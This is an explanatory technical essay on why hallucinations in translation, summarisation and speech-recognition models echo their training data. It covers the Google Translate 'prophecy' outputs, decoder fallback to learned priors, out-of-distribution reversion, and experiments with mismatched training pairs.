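# Why the errors of generative models resemble their training data

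## What invented output looks like and what needs explaining

Machine translation systems, speech recognisers and chatbots all write text in response to an input, such as a foreign sentence, a recording or a question. Sometimes they write things the input doesn't support, which researchers call hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which covers small additions as well as wholesale invention. One of its examples is a Chinese sentence meaning that Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday. A translation in which Mike goes "happily" and "with his friend" is a hallucination, because the Chinese mentions neither.

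Hallucinated text is usually grammatical and often resembles the model's training text. Some phrases also recur. For example, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes silence as sign-off phrases from online videos. These patterns need explaining because a system without usable input could in principle write anything.

### The Google Translate prophecies

In July 2018 the technology site Motherboard reported that typing the word "dog" 19 times into Google Translate and translating it from Maori into English produced a religious prophecy. It began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and ended with the claim that "we are increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". The Independent reported the same text for 18 repetitions. Strings of "ag", entered as Somali, produced English text about cubits, the "name of the LORD" and the "sons of Gershon". Kelleher (2018), in *Google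 Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, gives the language setting as Irish and quotes the full Gershon sentence, in which the tribe has 150,000 members.

Some users blamed demons, while others suspected that Google had fed private messages into the system. Google denied this and said only that the system had produced nonsense because users had entered nonsense. Two outside scientists offered Motherboard a better guess. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, explained that these models learn to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs", so a very strange input can yield a fluent but unrelated sentence. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies pointed out that little translated text exists for Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, so Google might have trained the system on the Bible, which is available in many languages. Rush agreed that this could account for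 some of the outputs. Google's spokesperson declined to say whether the training data included religious texts.

Google gave an explanation six months later. In The Verge's January 2019 interview *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language*, Macduff Hughes said that the usual reason was a language that "had a lot of religious text in the training data". He said that the model, given gibberish, "picks out something that's common in the training data on the target side", and that legal documents would have produced legalese. The target side is the language the system translates into, which in the Maori case is English, and English has plenty of secular text. His remark makes sense if the relevant data are the English halves of the Maori–English pairs, and Hughes did say that Google trained on whatever it could find for each language pair.

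Google supports the general account, but the particular texts remain conjecture because Hughes named none for Maori or Somali. The Bible cannot be the only source, because the Doomsday Clock is an invention of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The clock last stood at three minutes to midnight in 2015 and 2016, so the Maori output looks more like recent religious writing than scripture. Web collections contain both. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) cites an audit of a preliminary version of MADLAD-400, a large multilingual text collection, which found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages and of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37. MADLAD-400 is not the corpus behind the 2018 translator, but it gives an idea of what text is on the web for small languages.

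Not every output was religious. The Independent typed "goo" 13 times as Somali and got an obscene instruction. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) reports that one repeated Telugu character produced "Shenzhen Shenzhen Shaw International Airport (SSH)", apparently because of how the character sounds. People shared the prophecies because they were eerie, so the collection probably overstates how often religion came up. Google had replaced the original neural model by 2020, and the newer one rendered the Telugu string as "Sh sh sh". *Salute the Classic* (2024), which retested older translation problems on large language models, still found hallucinations when the text to translate came from an unfamiliar field.

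### How a translator writes a sentence

Translation systems of this type work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The encoder turns the source sentence into numbers. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Write x for the source and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the translation. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

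p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Each factor after the first depends on the source and the tokens already generated. Engineers train the system on millions of sentence pairs, adjusting its parameters to make the correct translations more probable. When the trained system translates, the simplest procedure, called greedy decoding, picks the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial sentences at each step and returns the best complete one it finds.

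The formula does not fix how much of each prediction must come from the source. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a neural translator as a language model of the target language that also receives a representation of the source. Older statistical systems, which assembled translations from a stock of phrases, had an explicit mechanism to ensure they covered every part of the source, but neural systems do not. If the encoder's representation of an input is far from anything in training, the decoder can continue from its own previous words, which are often enough to make the next word likely.

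### Kinds of hallucination

Translation researchers often use the word hallucination more narrowly than Ji and colleagues do. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, reserve it for severe failures and sort these by how they arise. A natural hallucination, which comes in two forms, is a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered source.

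A detached hallucination is fluent but has little or nothing to do with the source. In one example, the German sentence says that only very intensive checks can detect something, but the English output begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and says it is "a privilege to fight". An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats the same words or phrases. In one case, a German line about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas became a rambling sentence about the United States that uses the words "has been in the" three times and compares the country with itself.

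The boundary is less sharp than these examples suggest. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) notes that many fluent hallucinations keep some of the source's content, and its finer taxonomy separates fully detached translations from strongly detached ones.

A hallucination under perturbation occurs when a small change to a sentence that the system translates acceptably produces a translation that shares almost nothing with the earlier one. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) introduced a method for producing these hallucinations in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. The method inserts a single token into the source and scores the overlap between the two translations, counting an overlap near zero as a hallucination. According to the online explainer *Hallucination*, it worked on 73% of the sentences in a German–English test set with greedy decoding and on 48%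 with beam search. The test tries many tokens and several positions, so these figures don't measure the risk from one stray word. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) points out that misspellings and wrong capitals can have the same effect.

One of Motherboard's inputs comes close to this type. When the question "why are the translations so weird" was broken up by stray spaces and entered as Somali, it came back as "It is a great way to make it so much better." But Motherboard gave no translation of the unbroken question for comparison, so the case does not strictly meet the definition. The repeated "dog" does not clearly fit either, because it has no correct translation and the best a system can do is copy it.

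### What random noise would predict

A sentence that recurs in the output rules out simple noise, in which every token is equally likely at each step. The models of Raunak and colleagues had a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Noise of this kind would produce any given token with probability 10⁻⁴ at each step, and any given ten-token sentence with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. A billion such sentences form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches is roughly 5 × 10⁻²³.

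The recurrence has to be across different inputs, though. A translator with a fixed decoding procedure normally returns the same output for the same input, which is why The Independent could reproduce the prophecies. A fixed table that paired each input with a random sentence would also produce repeatable output.

A fairer comparison than uniform noise is a generator that draws each token independently, in proportion to its frequency in the corpus. Its output would contain "the" often and "Gershon" rarely, as the corpus does, but it would still not form sentences. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a frequency of one in a thousand, this generator produces the sentence with probability 10⁻³⁰. A decoder that uses the preceding tokens to give each next token a probability of one half produces it with a probability of about one in a thousand. Sentences recur only if each word depends on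 the words before it, and the decoder learns this dependence from its training text.

### Three claims of different strength

The statement that errors resemble the training data can mean several things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

The most modest claim is that the errors are fluent. Müller and colleagues trained a German–English system on medical text and tested it on medical text, software documentation, the Koran, law and film subtitles. One of them judged 100 sentences per field without knowing which system had written them. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. On average, 35% of the translations outside medicine were hallucinations, compared with 2% of the medical translations. A phrase-based statistical system trained on the same data had a rate of 4% outside medicine, so difficult input does not by itself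 produce fluent errors. We can infer little about the corpus from fluency, however, since any competent model of English would write fluent English.

A stronger claim is that errors share the topics and style of the particular training corpus. Koehn and Knowles (2017) give a good example in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained separate systems on five kinds of text and had each translate the German for "Look around you", a line from a film subtitle.

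| Training text | Neural system | Phrase-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

The input is the same in every row, so the differences must come from the training. The medical system produced what looks like the title of an agency document, and the Koran system produced an admonition. The older systems mostly left German words untranslated, which warns the reader that something is wrong. Koehn and Knowles worried that fluent inventions would mislead people who use translation to get the gist of a text. But this is one sentence, which they picked as an example, and the law system's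 output is neither legal text nor English. Müller and colleagues' medical system similarly turned the German for "But be subtle about it" into a statement about pharmacokinetics in patients with renal impairment, including a reference to "section 5.2".

The strongest claim is that errors are copies of particular sentences in the training data. The cross-reference certainly looks like a leftover from a drug leaflet, and the "wheel of history" line echoes a saying of Mussolini's that a decoder is unlikely to have composed independently. But an output can sound copied without being an exact copy. The Gershon sentence gives the number of Gershonites as 150,000, while the number in Numbers 3:22 is 7,500. Checking whether a sentence was copied requires searching the training data, which outsiders cannot do for a commercial system. Raunak and colleagues could do this for their own models, and they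 found exact copies of training sentences among the outputs of models they had deliberately trained on mismatched pairs.

### Three explanations and where they part

One explanation is that when the input carries little usable information, the decoder falls back on the text it is most likely to write in general. Hughes explains the prophecies in essentially this way. Another is that the model learns to write unrelated text from faulty training pairs, in which the translation does not match the source. According to the memorisation account, a model handles some unusual training examples only because it has seen those exact examples, and a small change to one of them is enough to make the output go badly wrong.

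These explanations can each be true of different errors, but they predict different things. A decoder that falls back on frequent patterns in its training text should hallucinate even if that text is perfectly clean, whereas removing mismatched pairs should prevent the errors they cause. Fallback should occur mostly when the input is nonsense or about an unfamiliar subject, and memorisation errors when it is a slightly altered copy of a training sentence. The fallback explanation also implies that the source contributes little to the words of a hallucination, which researchers can try to measure. It explains common phrases better than rare ones, so an exact copy of an obscure sentence would be evidence for faulty pairs or memorisation.

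Two kinds of error fit poorly with all three. In the first, the input is clear, but the system still replaces the right answer with a more familiar one, such as a famous name instead of an obscure one. In the second, the output does not resemble the corpus at all: the system loops, copies the source unchanged or stops before writing anything.

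## When the input says little, the decoder falls back on what it usually writes

Google explained the Maori prophecies by saying that a translator given gibberish writes something common in its training text. Probability theory gives a reason to expect this. The less an input reveals about the right output, the more a good guess depends on which outputs are common in general. If the input reveals nothing, the best guess is the most common output.

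### Bayes' rule with clear and unclear inputs

Write x for the input and y for a possible output. Bayes' rule states that

p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y) / p(x)

The prior, p(y), is the probability of the output y before the input is known. The likelihood, p(x | y), is the probability of the input x if y is the right output. Since p(x) is the same for every output, it only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Researchers often leave it out and write p(y | x) ∝ p(y) × p(x | y), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

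Suppose a translator can write only three sentences, A, B and C, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of its training text.

| Sentence | Prior | Likelihood of a clear input | Result | Likelihood of an uninformative input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

For the clear input, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.006, 0.003 and 0.09. Dividing these by their sum, 0.099, gives 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91. C is by far the most probable, although it is the rarest sentence. The uninformative input is equally likely under all three sentences, so the likelihoods cancel and the probabilities stay equal to the priors.

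A can be the most probable output even when the input favours C. If a noisy input is three times as likely under C as under A or B, the posterior probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A is still the most probable because its prior is six times as high as C's. C becomes more probable than A only if the input is more than six times as likely under C as under A.

### Why defaults recur word for word

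Most translation systems search for the most probable output, so a thousand different unintelligible inputs would produce a thousand copies of A. A system that drew its sentence at random from these probabilities would produce A only 60% of the time. Searching for the most probable output therefore makes the errors much more repetitive than the training text. The same would happen with a realistic corpus, even if its most common sentence made up only one in ten thousand.

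Real decoders choose tokens instead of whole sentences, but the rule applies at each step in the same way:

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) ∝ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × p(x | y₁, …, yₜ)

The first factor is the probability of the next token given the tokens before it, which is what a language model computes. When the input is uninformative, the second factor is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder writes as a language model would.

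A decoder that chooses one token at a time can miss the most common training sentence. Imagine that 40% of the training sentences are "Take heed", 30% are "In Paris" and 30% are "In Rome". Greedy decoding starts with "In", because 60% of the sentences start that way, so it never produces "Take heed". A slight influence from the input can also change the first word, and the decoder then continues with a different familiar sentence. This may be why Google Translate's users got different invented text from "dog", "ag" and "goo".

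A decoder can also fall back on familiar phrases in the middle of a sentence. Müller and colleagues gave their medical translation model a German sentence saying that production in Turkey equals 1.3% of Chinese production. The model's output included "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug manufacturers use these cells to produce proteins, so "Chinese" often begins that phrase in medical text. The model took the number and the word "Chinese" from the source, then completed the familiar phrase.

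### What training leaves open

The weak point of this account is that an ordinary translation model doesn't apply Bayes' rule. Some systems, called noisy channel models, do apply it by multiplying the results of one network for p(y) and another for p(x | y), so the score depends partly on how well the output accounts for the input. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (2016) compares such a model with a direct one, which learns p(y | x) as a single function. The direct model dropped the key phrase "coping with" from one sentence and failed to translate the Chinese word for "investigation" in another, while the channel model tended to avoid such omissions. The thesis *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) describes the general problem as direct models depending too much on the words already written and too little on the input.

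Training a direct model doesn't constrain its output for inputs unlike anything in its training pairs. Two translators could agree on every training sentence and still respond differently to 19 repetitions of "dog". One might produce its most common sentence and the other, confidently, a rare one.

Bayes' rule returns the priors when the likelihoods are equal. The likelihoods of gibberish are all small, but they can still differ greatly, so the rule doesn't guarantee a fallback to the priors. If a string has a likelihood of 10⁻⁹ under C and 10⁻¹² under A and B, then C gets a probability of 99%. The fallback explanation therefore also assumes that unfamiliar inputs have little influence on what a trained network produces, which only experiments can establish.

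### Reversion to the best constant guess

The most direct evidence for the premise comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The common view was that neural networks behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in their training data. Kang and colleagues found that predictions often drift towards a single constant as the inputs become stranger. This constant is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a network could make if it had to give the same answer to every input:

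f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, yₙ)], with n = N

N is the number of training examples, y₁ to yₙ are their correct answers, and L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The inputs don't appear in the formula. For a classifier with the usual loss, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and the best constant guess gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If the labels were the three sentences above, those probabilities would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the prior. For a network that predicts a number, when the penalty is the squared error, the best constant guess is the average of the training answers.

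Kang and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. In some cases they altered the test inputs to make them stranger, for example by blurring photographs of faces. In others they used natural differences, such as training a network on photographs and testing it on sketches.

To measure how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and averaged the probability it gave to the correct answer on the test set. A score of 0.5 means the sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the best constant guess. This distance generally fell as the score rose, and the trend held across three loss functions and several network designs.

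The text result is the most relevant to language, but it is weaker than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. This selection could have produced part of the effect, because networks tend to be less certain about the cases they get wrong, and less certain predictions are often closer to the label frequencies.

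### Why the input loses its influence

Kang and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Each layer of a network multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, then adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly only to patterns that were useful on the training data. An unfamiliar input partly falls outside these patterns, so the multiplication shrinks it. The signal weakens from layer to layer while the biases stay the same size, so the output ends up depending mostly on the biases.

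For a classifier, the last step looks like this:

output = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the signal from the earlier layers, W is the weights, b is the biases, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If h shrinks to zero, the output is softmax(b). Biases of log 0.6, log 0.3 and log 0.1 then give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network would have stored the prior in its biases without anyone designing it to.

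In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank as Kang and colleagues rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. They also calculated what the networks would produce if the signal at a late layer were exactly zero, and the output was close to the best constant guess. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, showed the same pattern. Their mathematical analysis of simplified networks explains why the output matches the best constant only if the training examples that the network classifies least securely have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, because the final bias depends on those examples.

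If this account is right, changing what a network learns to predict should change its default. Kang and colleagues tested this by training a network to predict the reward for each choice in a labelling task. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, which makes abstaining the default choice. As the images got noisier, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its default is a mixture of labels.

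### Where reversion fails

Some unfamiliar inputs have the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits with a standard method for fooling classifiers, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The altered images were further from the training data than the originals, but the predictions moved away from the best constant and the internal signal grew. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces and gave them to a network that predicts age. The network predicted higher ages, and Kang and colleagues suggest it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs brought the predictions closer to the constant. An unfamiliar input can therefore dominate the output if it contains a pattern the network responds to.

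Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe a further limit to this result. They accept it for networks with many inputs whose outputs or internal signals are bounded, such as a classifier's probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. But a network that predicts an unrestricted number from a few inputs often continues the trend at the edge of its training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network to compute x² for values between −3 and 3, where the average answer is 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, far from both the average and the correct answer of 40,000.

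Text decoders have features that favour stability. They produce probabilities, and the widely used transformer design contains normalisation layers, which rescale the internal signal to a standard range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory of very wide networks to show that one such layer keeps the output bounded however far the input is from the training data. But a bounded output can still be far from the prior, as when a decoder gives a rare sentence a probability of 0.99. One of the networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² had bounded units and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, far from the average of 3.

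Text generators also differ from classifiers. At each step a decoder works like a classifier that chooses among tokens, but it has two inputs, the source and the text already written. If both lost their influence, the best constant guess would be the overall frequency of each token, and greedy decoding would write the most common token repeatedly. A decoder can invent fluent text only if the source loses its influence while the previous words keep theirs. Kang and colleagues didn't test this, because their networks gave one answer per input and wrote no text.

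### Comparing a model that has the source with one that doesn't

Testing this idea on text generators requires knowing what a decoder would write without the source. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) trained two networks of the same design on WikiBio, which pairs biographical tables from Wikipedia with the opening sentences of the articles. One network learned to write the sentence from the table, while the other never saw the tables and learned only which words tend to follow which. Comparing their predictions shows which words the table helps to predict.

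If the table lists a birth month, the network that has the table puts most of its probability on that month, while the other spreads its probability over all twelve. The pattern reverses when the sentence contains something that the table does not. Suppose the sentence describes someone as "a french writer" and the table gives the profession but not the nationality. After "a", the network with the table expects "writer" and gives "french" very little probability. The network without it gives some probability to many continuations, including nationalities, so it does better on "french". Fillippova turned this into a score:

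score = (number of tokens that the network with the source predicts wrongly and the network without it finds more probable) / (total number of tokens)

The score allows for reasonable inferences. One sentence described Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager, although the table had no field for occupation. A simpler method that counted shared words rated the sentence as largely unsupported, but Filippova's score for unsupported content was zero, because the table listed his clubs and his years as a manager.

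Filippova wanted to find unsupported content in the training sentences, and gave each training example one of five tags based on its score. The trained system then wrote new sentences using the tag for the least unsupported content. Human raters judged 66% of these sentences faithful to the table, compared with 51% for the same system without tags, and the sentences covered as many table entries as those written without tags. Comparing the two networks therefore does pick out something useful. But the second network only approximates the prior, because it measures how predictable a sentence is without the source, and the first network's decoder may have learned somewhat different patterns.

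van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used a similar comparison while a system was writing. They studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and proposed that a summariser turns to frequent text when it is unsure how to continue. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is low when one next token is almost certain and high when many are possible. In 500 reference summaries where people had marked the unsupported words, entropy was higher at the start of an unsupported passage than at supported words. The averages were 4.20 and 3.69 for a summariser trained only on this task, and 3.12 and 2.39 for one with earlier general training.

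To counteract the prior, van der Poel and colleagues changed how the system scored tokens whenever its entropy was high:

score = log p(next token | previous tokens, source) − λ × log p(next token | previous tokens)

The second probability comes from a separate language model, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the scores of tokens that are common regardless of the source. In the summariser trained only on this task, the first words of unsupported passages fell by an average of 1,272 places in the ranking of possible tokens, but supported words still fell by 987. Two automatic measures of factual accuracy moved in opposite directions. The entropy figures show only a correlation, since a word may be hard to predict because the article doesn't support it.

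### Running the decoder with the encoder removed

Speech researchers have tried to measure a recogniser's prior, meaning the probabilities it has learned for which words follow which. In *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) wanted recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of voice searches, dictation and conversation to transcribe audiobooks. Adding a language model trained on books helps, but the recogniser still applies the prior from its original training. The researchers wanted to measure that prior so they could subtract it and use the book model's probabilities instead.

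The exact prior of a recogniser is an average over every possible recording, which nobody can compute. Meng and colleagues approximated it by setting the encoder's contribution to zero and having the decoder predict each token from the previous ones. They measured the quality of these predictions by perplexity, which expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. Random guessing among their tokens would have a perplexity of 4,000, while a language model trained separately on the same transcripts had a perplexity of 30. Without its encoder, their transducer, which has a separate component for predicting the next token from the earlier ones, had a perplexity of 99. Their attention-based encoder–decoder, a design closer to the translators discussed above, had a perplexity of 797. Both had learned something about word order, but the second decoder was a poor language model without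 its encoder.

On clean audiobook recordings, the transducer got 9.0% of words wrong on its own and 7.5% with the book language model added. When Meng and colleagues also subtracted the estimated internal prior, the error rate fell to 6.4%. The prior a recogniser learns from its training transcripts therefore affects transcription even when the speech is clear.

The method has a serious problem, however, because a decoder never receives zeros in place of encoder output during training. *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared recognisers with different encoders. With an older recurrent encoder, the zeroed decoder had a perplexity of 387. With a transformer encoder it was 6,247, close to random guessing among the 7,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues then left the recogniser unchanged and trained a small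 network to supply a substitute for the missing encoder information, which lowered the transformer version's perplexity to 428.

The older encoder's values were spread evenly around zero, so zero was a reasonable neutral value. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) justifies using zeros in a similar way, but warns that the estimate becomes unpredictable when the speech is unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues' improvement shows that a decoder can contain a good language model even if zeros don't reveal it. It doesn't show that bad audio would reveal it, because they trained their substitute specifically to make the decoder predict transcripts well. "No input" can mean zeros, silence or gibberish, and a decoder may have a different default for each.

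The source of the prior can also differ between recognisers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) explains that Whisper's decoder learned its implicit language model from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, while some newer recognisers pass the audio to a language model that had already learned from text. The newer recognisers' defaults could therefore come from text that never accompanied a recording.

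Researchers now make similar comparisons for other kinds of input. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) measures how much the internal state of a sign language translation model changes when the video is missing. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) hides the parts of an image that a vision-language model attends to most, to expose what the model would write from its language prior. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) decodes words from magnetic recordings of the brain. When trained only on the language objective, the system scored above chance even on all-zero recordings, because it chose frequent words. Adding an objective that tied its predictions to the sound of the speech reduced its accuracy on zeros to chance. How strongly a decoder falls back on frequent words therefore depends on the training objective as well as the frequencies in the data.

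### Translation outside the training field

Müller and colleagues' medical translator hallucinated far more often on non-medical texts than on medical ones. They also checked some simpler explanations for its failures, including whether the non-medical texts were just harder to translate. A system trained on all five fields averaged 35.4 BLEU on those texts, against 11.7 for the medical system, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

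Unknown words may also cause errors, but they don't explain the differences between fields. About 20% of the words in the software texts were absent from the medical training data, as were 18–19% of the words in the Koran and the subtitles. Yet the medical system scored 17.1 on software and only 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on the subtitles.

In 2017 Koehn and Knowles found that neural translation systems did worse than older phrase-based ones on unfamiliar fields in almost every case. Two years later, Müller and colleagues' neural and phrase-based systems had nearly equal average scores but failed in different ways. On the Koran, 36% of the neural translations were fluent, compared with 2% of the phrase-based ones. Across the unfamiliar fields, 84% of the neural translations were inadequate, compared with 57% of the phrase-based ones. This pattern would be expected if the neural decoder kept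 generating text as a language model when it was no longer using the source.

Müller and colleagues also tried to make the translator depend more on its source. In one method, training rewarded translations from which a network could reconstruct the original sentence, but this reduced hallucinations only from 35% to 29%. The experiment shows that unfamiliar text leads the translator to invent fluent sentences, but we can't tell from these rates whether they were the decoder's most probable sentences. Researchers use attribution methods to study how much the source contributed to each invented word.

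### When the missing message reaches the decoder

A decoder can also write nothing, which may be the right output for silence or gibberish. It ends its text by choosing a special end token, so choosing that token first produces an empty output. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, compared this token's score with those of ordinary words in several speech recognisers and translators. Relative to ordinary words, the end token scored higher on inputs without a message than on real ones, but a word often still scored higher than it did.

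In Whisper, a simple classifier that read the decoder's internal state could separate speech from other sounds almost perfectly after the first decoder layer. The classifier was trained and tested on clips from the same collections, so it may do worse on new recordings. The result still complicates the fallback explanation, because the decoder's internal state reflects that the input contains no speech, yet this doesn't change which token scores highest.

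A low prior for empty transcripts would explain why Whisper writes words when nobody speaks. If almost every training example has words in its transcript, an empty transcript becomes the most probable one only when the evidence for silence is very strong. To test whether the frequency of empty transcripts has this effect, Borodin and colleagues retrained only the part of Whisper that scores the end token and varied the share of non-speech clips from 10% to 90%. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds of ending immediately should rise one for one with the log odds of that share. The estimated slope was 1.29, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.65, and it varied between model sizes. The scores clearly follow the frequencies in the training data, though not exactly as the rule predicts. Since the share of empty transcripts in Whisper's original training data is unknown, the test can't establish why the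 released model writes words during silence.

Damaging the encoder doesn't reliably produce fluent invention either. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of two speech recognisers and had a language model judge 354 of the resulting transcripts, none of which was a fluent invention. The transcripts stayed on topic when a middle block of the encoder was skipped, but skipping the last block destroyed them. One recogniser then produced mostly garbled fragments such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter". It has no component that predicts words from earlier words, so it had no language model to fall back on.

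The other recogniser does have such a component, and 98% of its transcripts after the same damage were repetition loops. Skipping a block scrambles the signal from the audio rather than weakening it, and the decoder may respond quite differently to a strong but meaningless signal than to a weak one. The fallback explanation is compatible with this result only if we specify how the source loses its influence.

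## Faulty training pairs teach the model what to invent

Much of the training data for translation comes from the web, where software guesses, sometimes wrongly, which sentences from different pages are translations of each other. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) gives an example from a standard French–German collection. The French line is about Pikauba, a cheese from the Fromagerie Hamel. Its supposed German translation is a headline that calls Pule, a donkey-milk cheese, the most expensive cheese in the world.

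Training treats this pair like any other and makes the headline more probable as a translation of the French line. The model therefore learns to write text that its source doesn't support. Such corpus noise could cause hallucinations even if strange inputs still influenced the decoder, because the model has learned incorrect translations.

### Four patterns of mismatch

Raunak and colleagues proposed that the way training pairs are mismatched determines the kind of hallucination a model produces. They trained a German–English model on 160,000 pairs from IWSLT 2014, a collection of translated talks. They trained four more models on the same pairs plus 21,000 mismatched ones, about 12% of the enlarged corpus. The mismatched sentences came from WMT 2014, a larger and more varied collection, and from a set of 21 unrelated source–target pairs.

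The four models differed only in how often the mismatched sources and targets recurred. One model got 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated target. Another got 21,000 different sources but only 21 targets, each used 1,000 times. Raunak and colleagues gave a third model 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets. The last model got 21 fixed wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times.

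There are good reasons to expect different errors from these models. Take a source x that appears with 1,000 different targets, y₁ to y₁₀₀₀. Its average training loss is

L = −(1/1000) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x) + … + log p(y₁₀₀₀ | x)]

The loss is lowest when the model gives each target a probability of 1/1000. A model that can't store all the targets can reduce the loss by learning what they have in common, such as frequent openings and phrases. The result is close to the prior, as with Kang and colleagues' best constant guess, so repeated sources in effect train the decoder to fall back on the prior. Raunak and colleagues describe the effect more loosely, as instability in a decoder that must produce many different translations of the same input.

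A model trained on repeated targets learns those particular sentences. Each of the 21 targets makes up 0.55% of the corpus, a very large share for a whole sentence. Suppose that, for some new source, the model divides half of its probability equally among these stock sentences, giving each about 2.4%, and the other half among attempts at translation. If the correct translation has 20 tokens and each gets a probability of 0.8 within that half, its total probability is 0.5 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.6%. A search for the most probable sentence would therefore return a stock sentence.

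Fixed wrong pairs should do less damage elsewhere. They don't conflict, so the model can learn the 21 false translations without changing how it translates other sentences. When all the sources and targets are different, the model has no particular sentence to learn, but it may still learn that sources of this kind help little in predicting their targets. Raunak and colleagues compared the finished models' outputs, but didn't test these mechanisms by tracking the encoder and decoder during training.

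### What the models wrote

The test used the sources from the 21 unrelated pairs, and Raunak and colleagues identified the hallucinations by hand. They also repeated the experiment for English-to-German translation. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Added pairs | German to English, out of 21 | English to German, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
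| Different sources, different targets | 7 hallucinations, no exact copies | 3 hallucinations, no exact copies |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies | 2 hallucinations, both exact copies |
| Repeated sources, different targets | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | 10 oscillatory hallucinations |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | All 21 wrong targets reproduced | All 21 wrong targets reproduced |

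When the training pairs had repeated targets, 38% of the English outputs were exact training sentences. When they had repeated sources, 76% of the outputs were oscillatory. The rates were lower in the other direction, at 10% and 48%.

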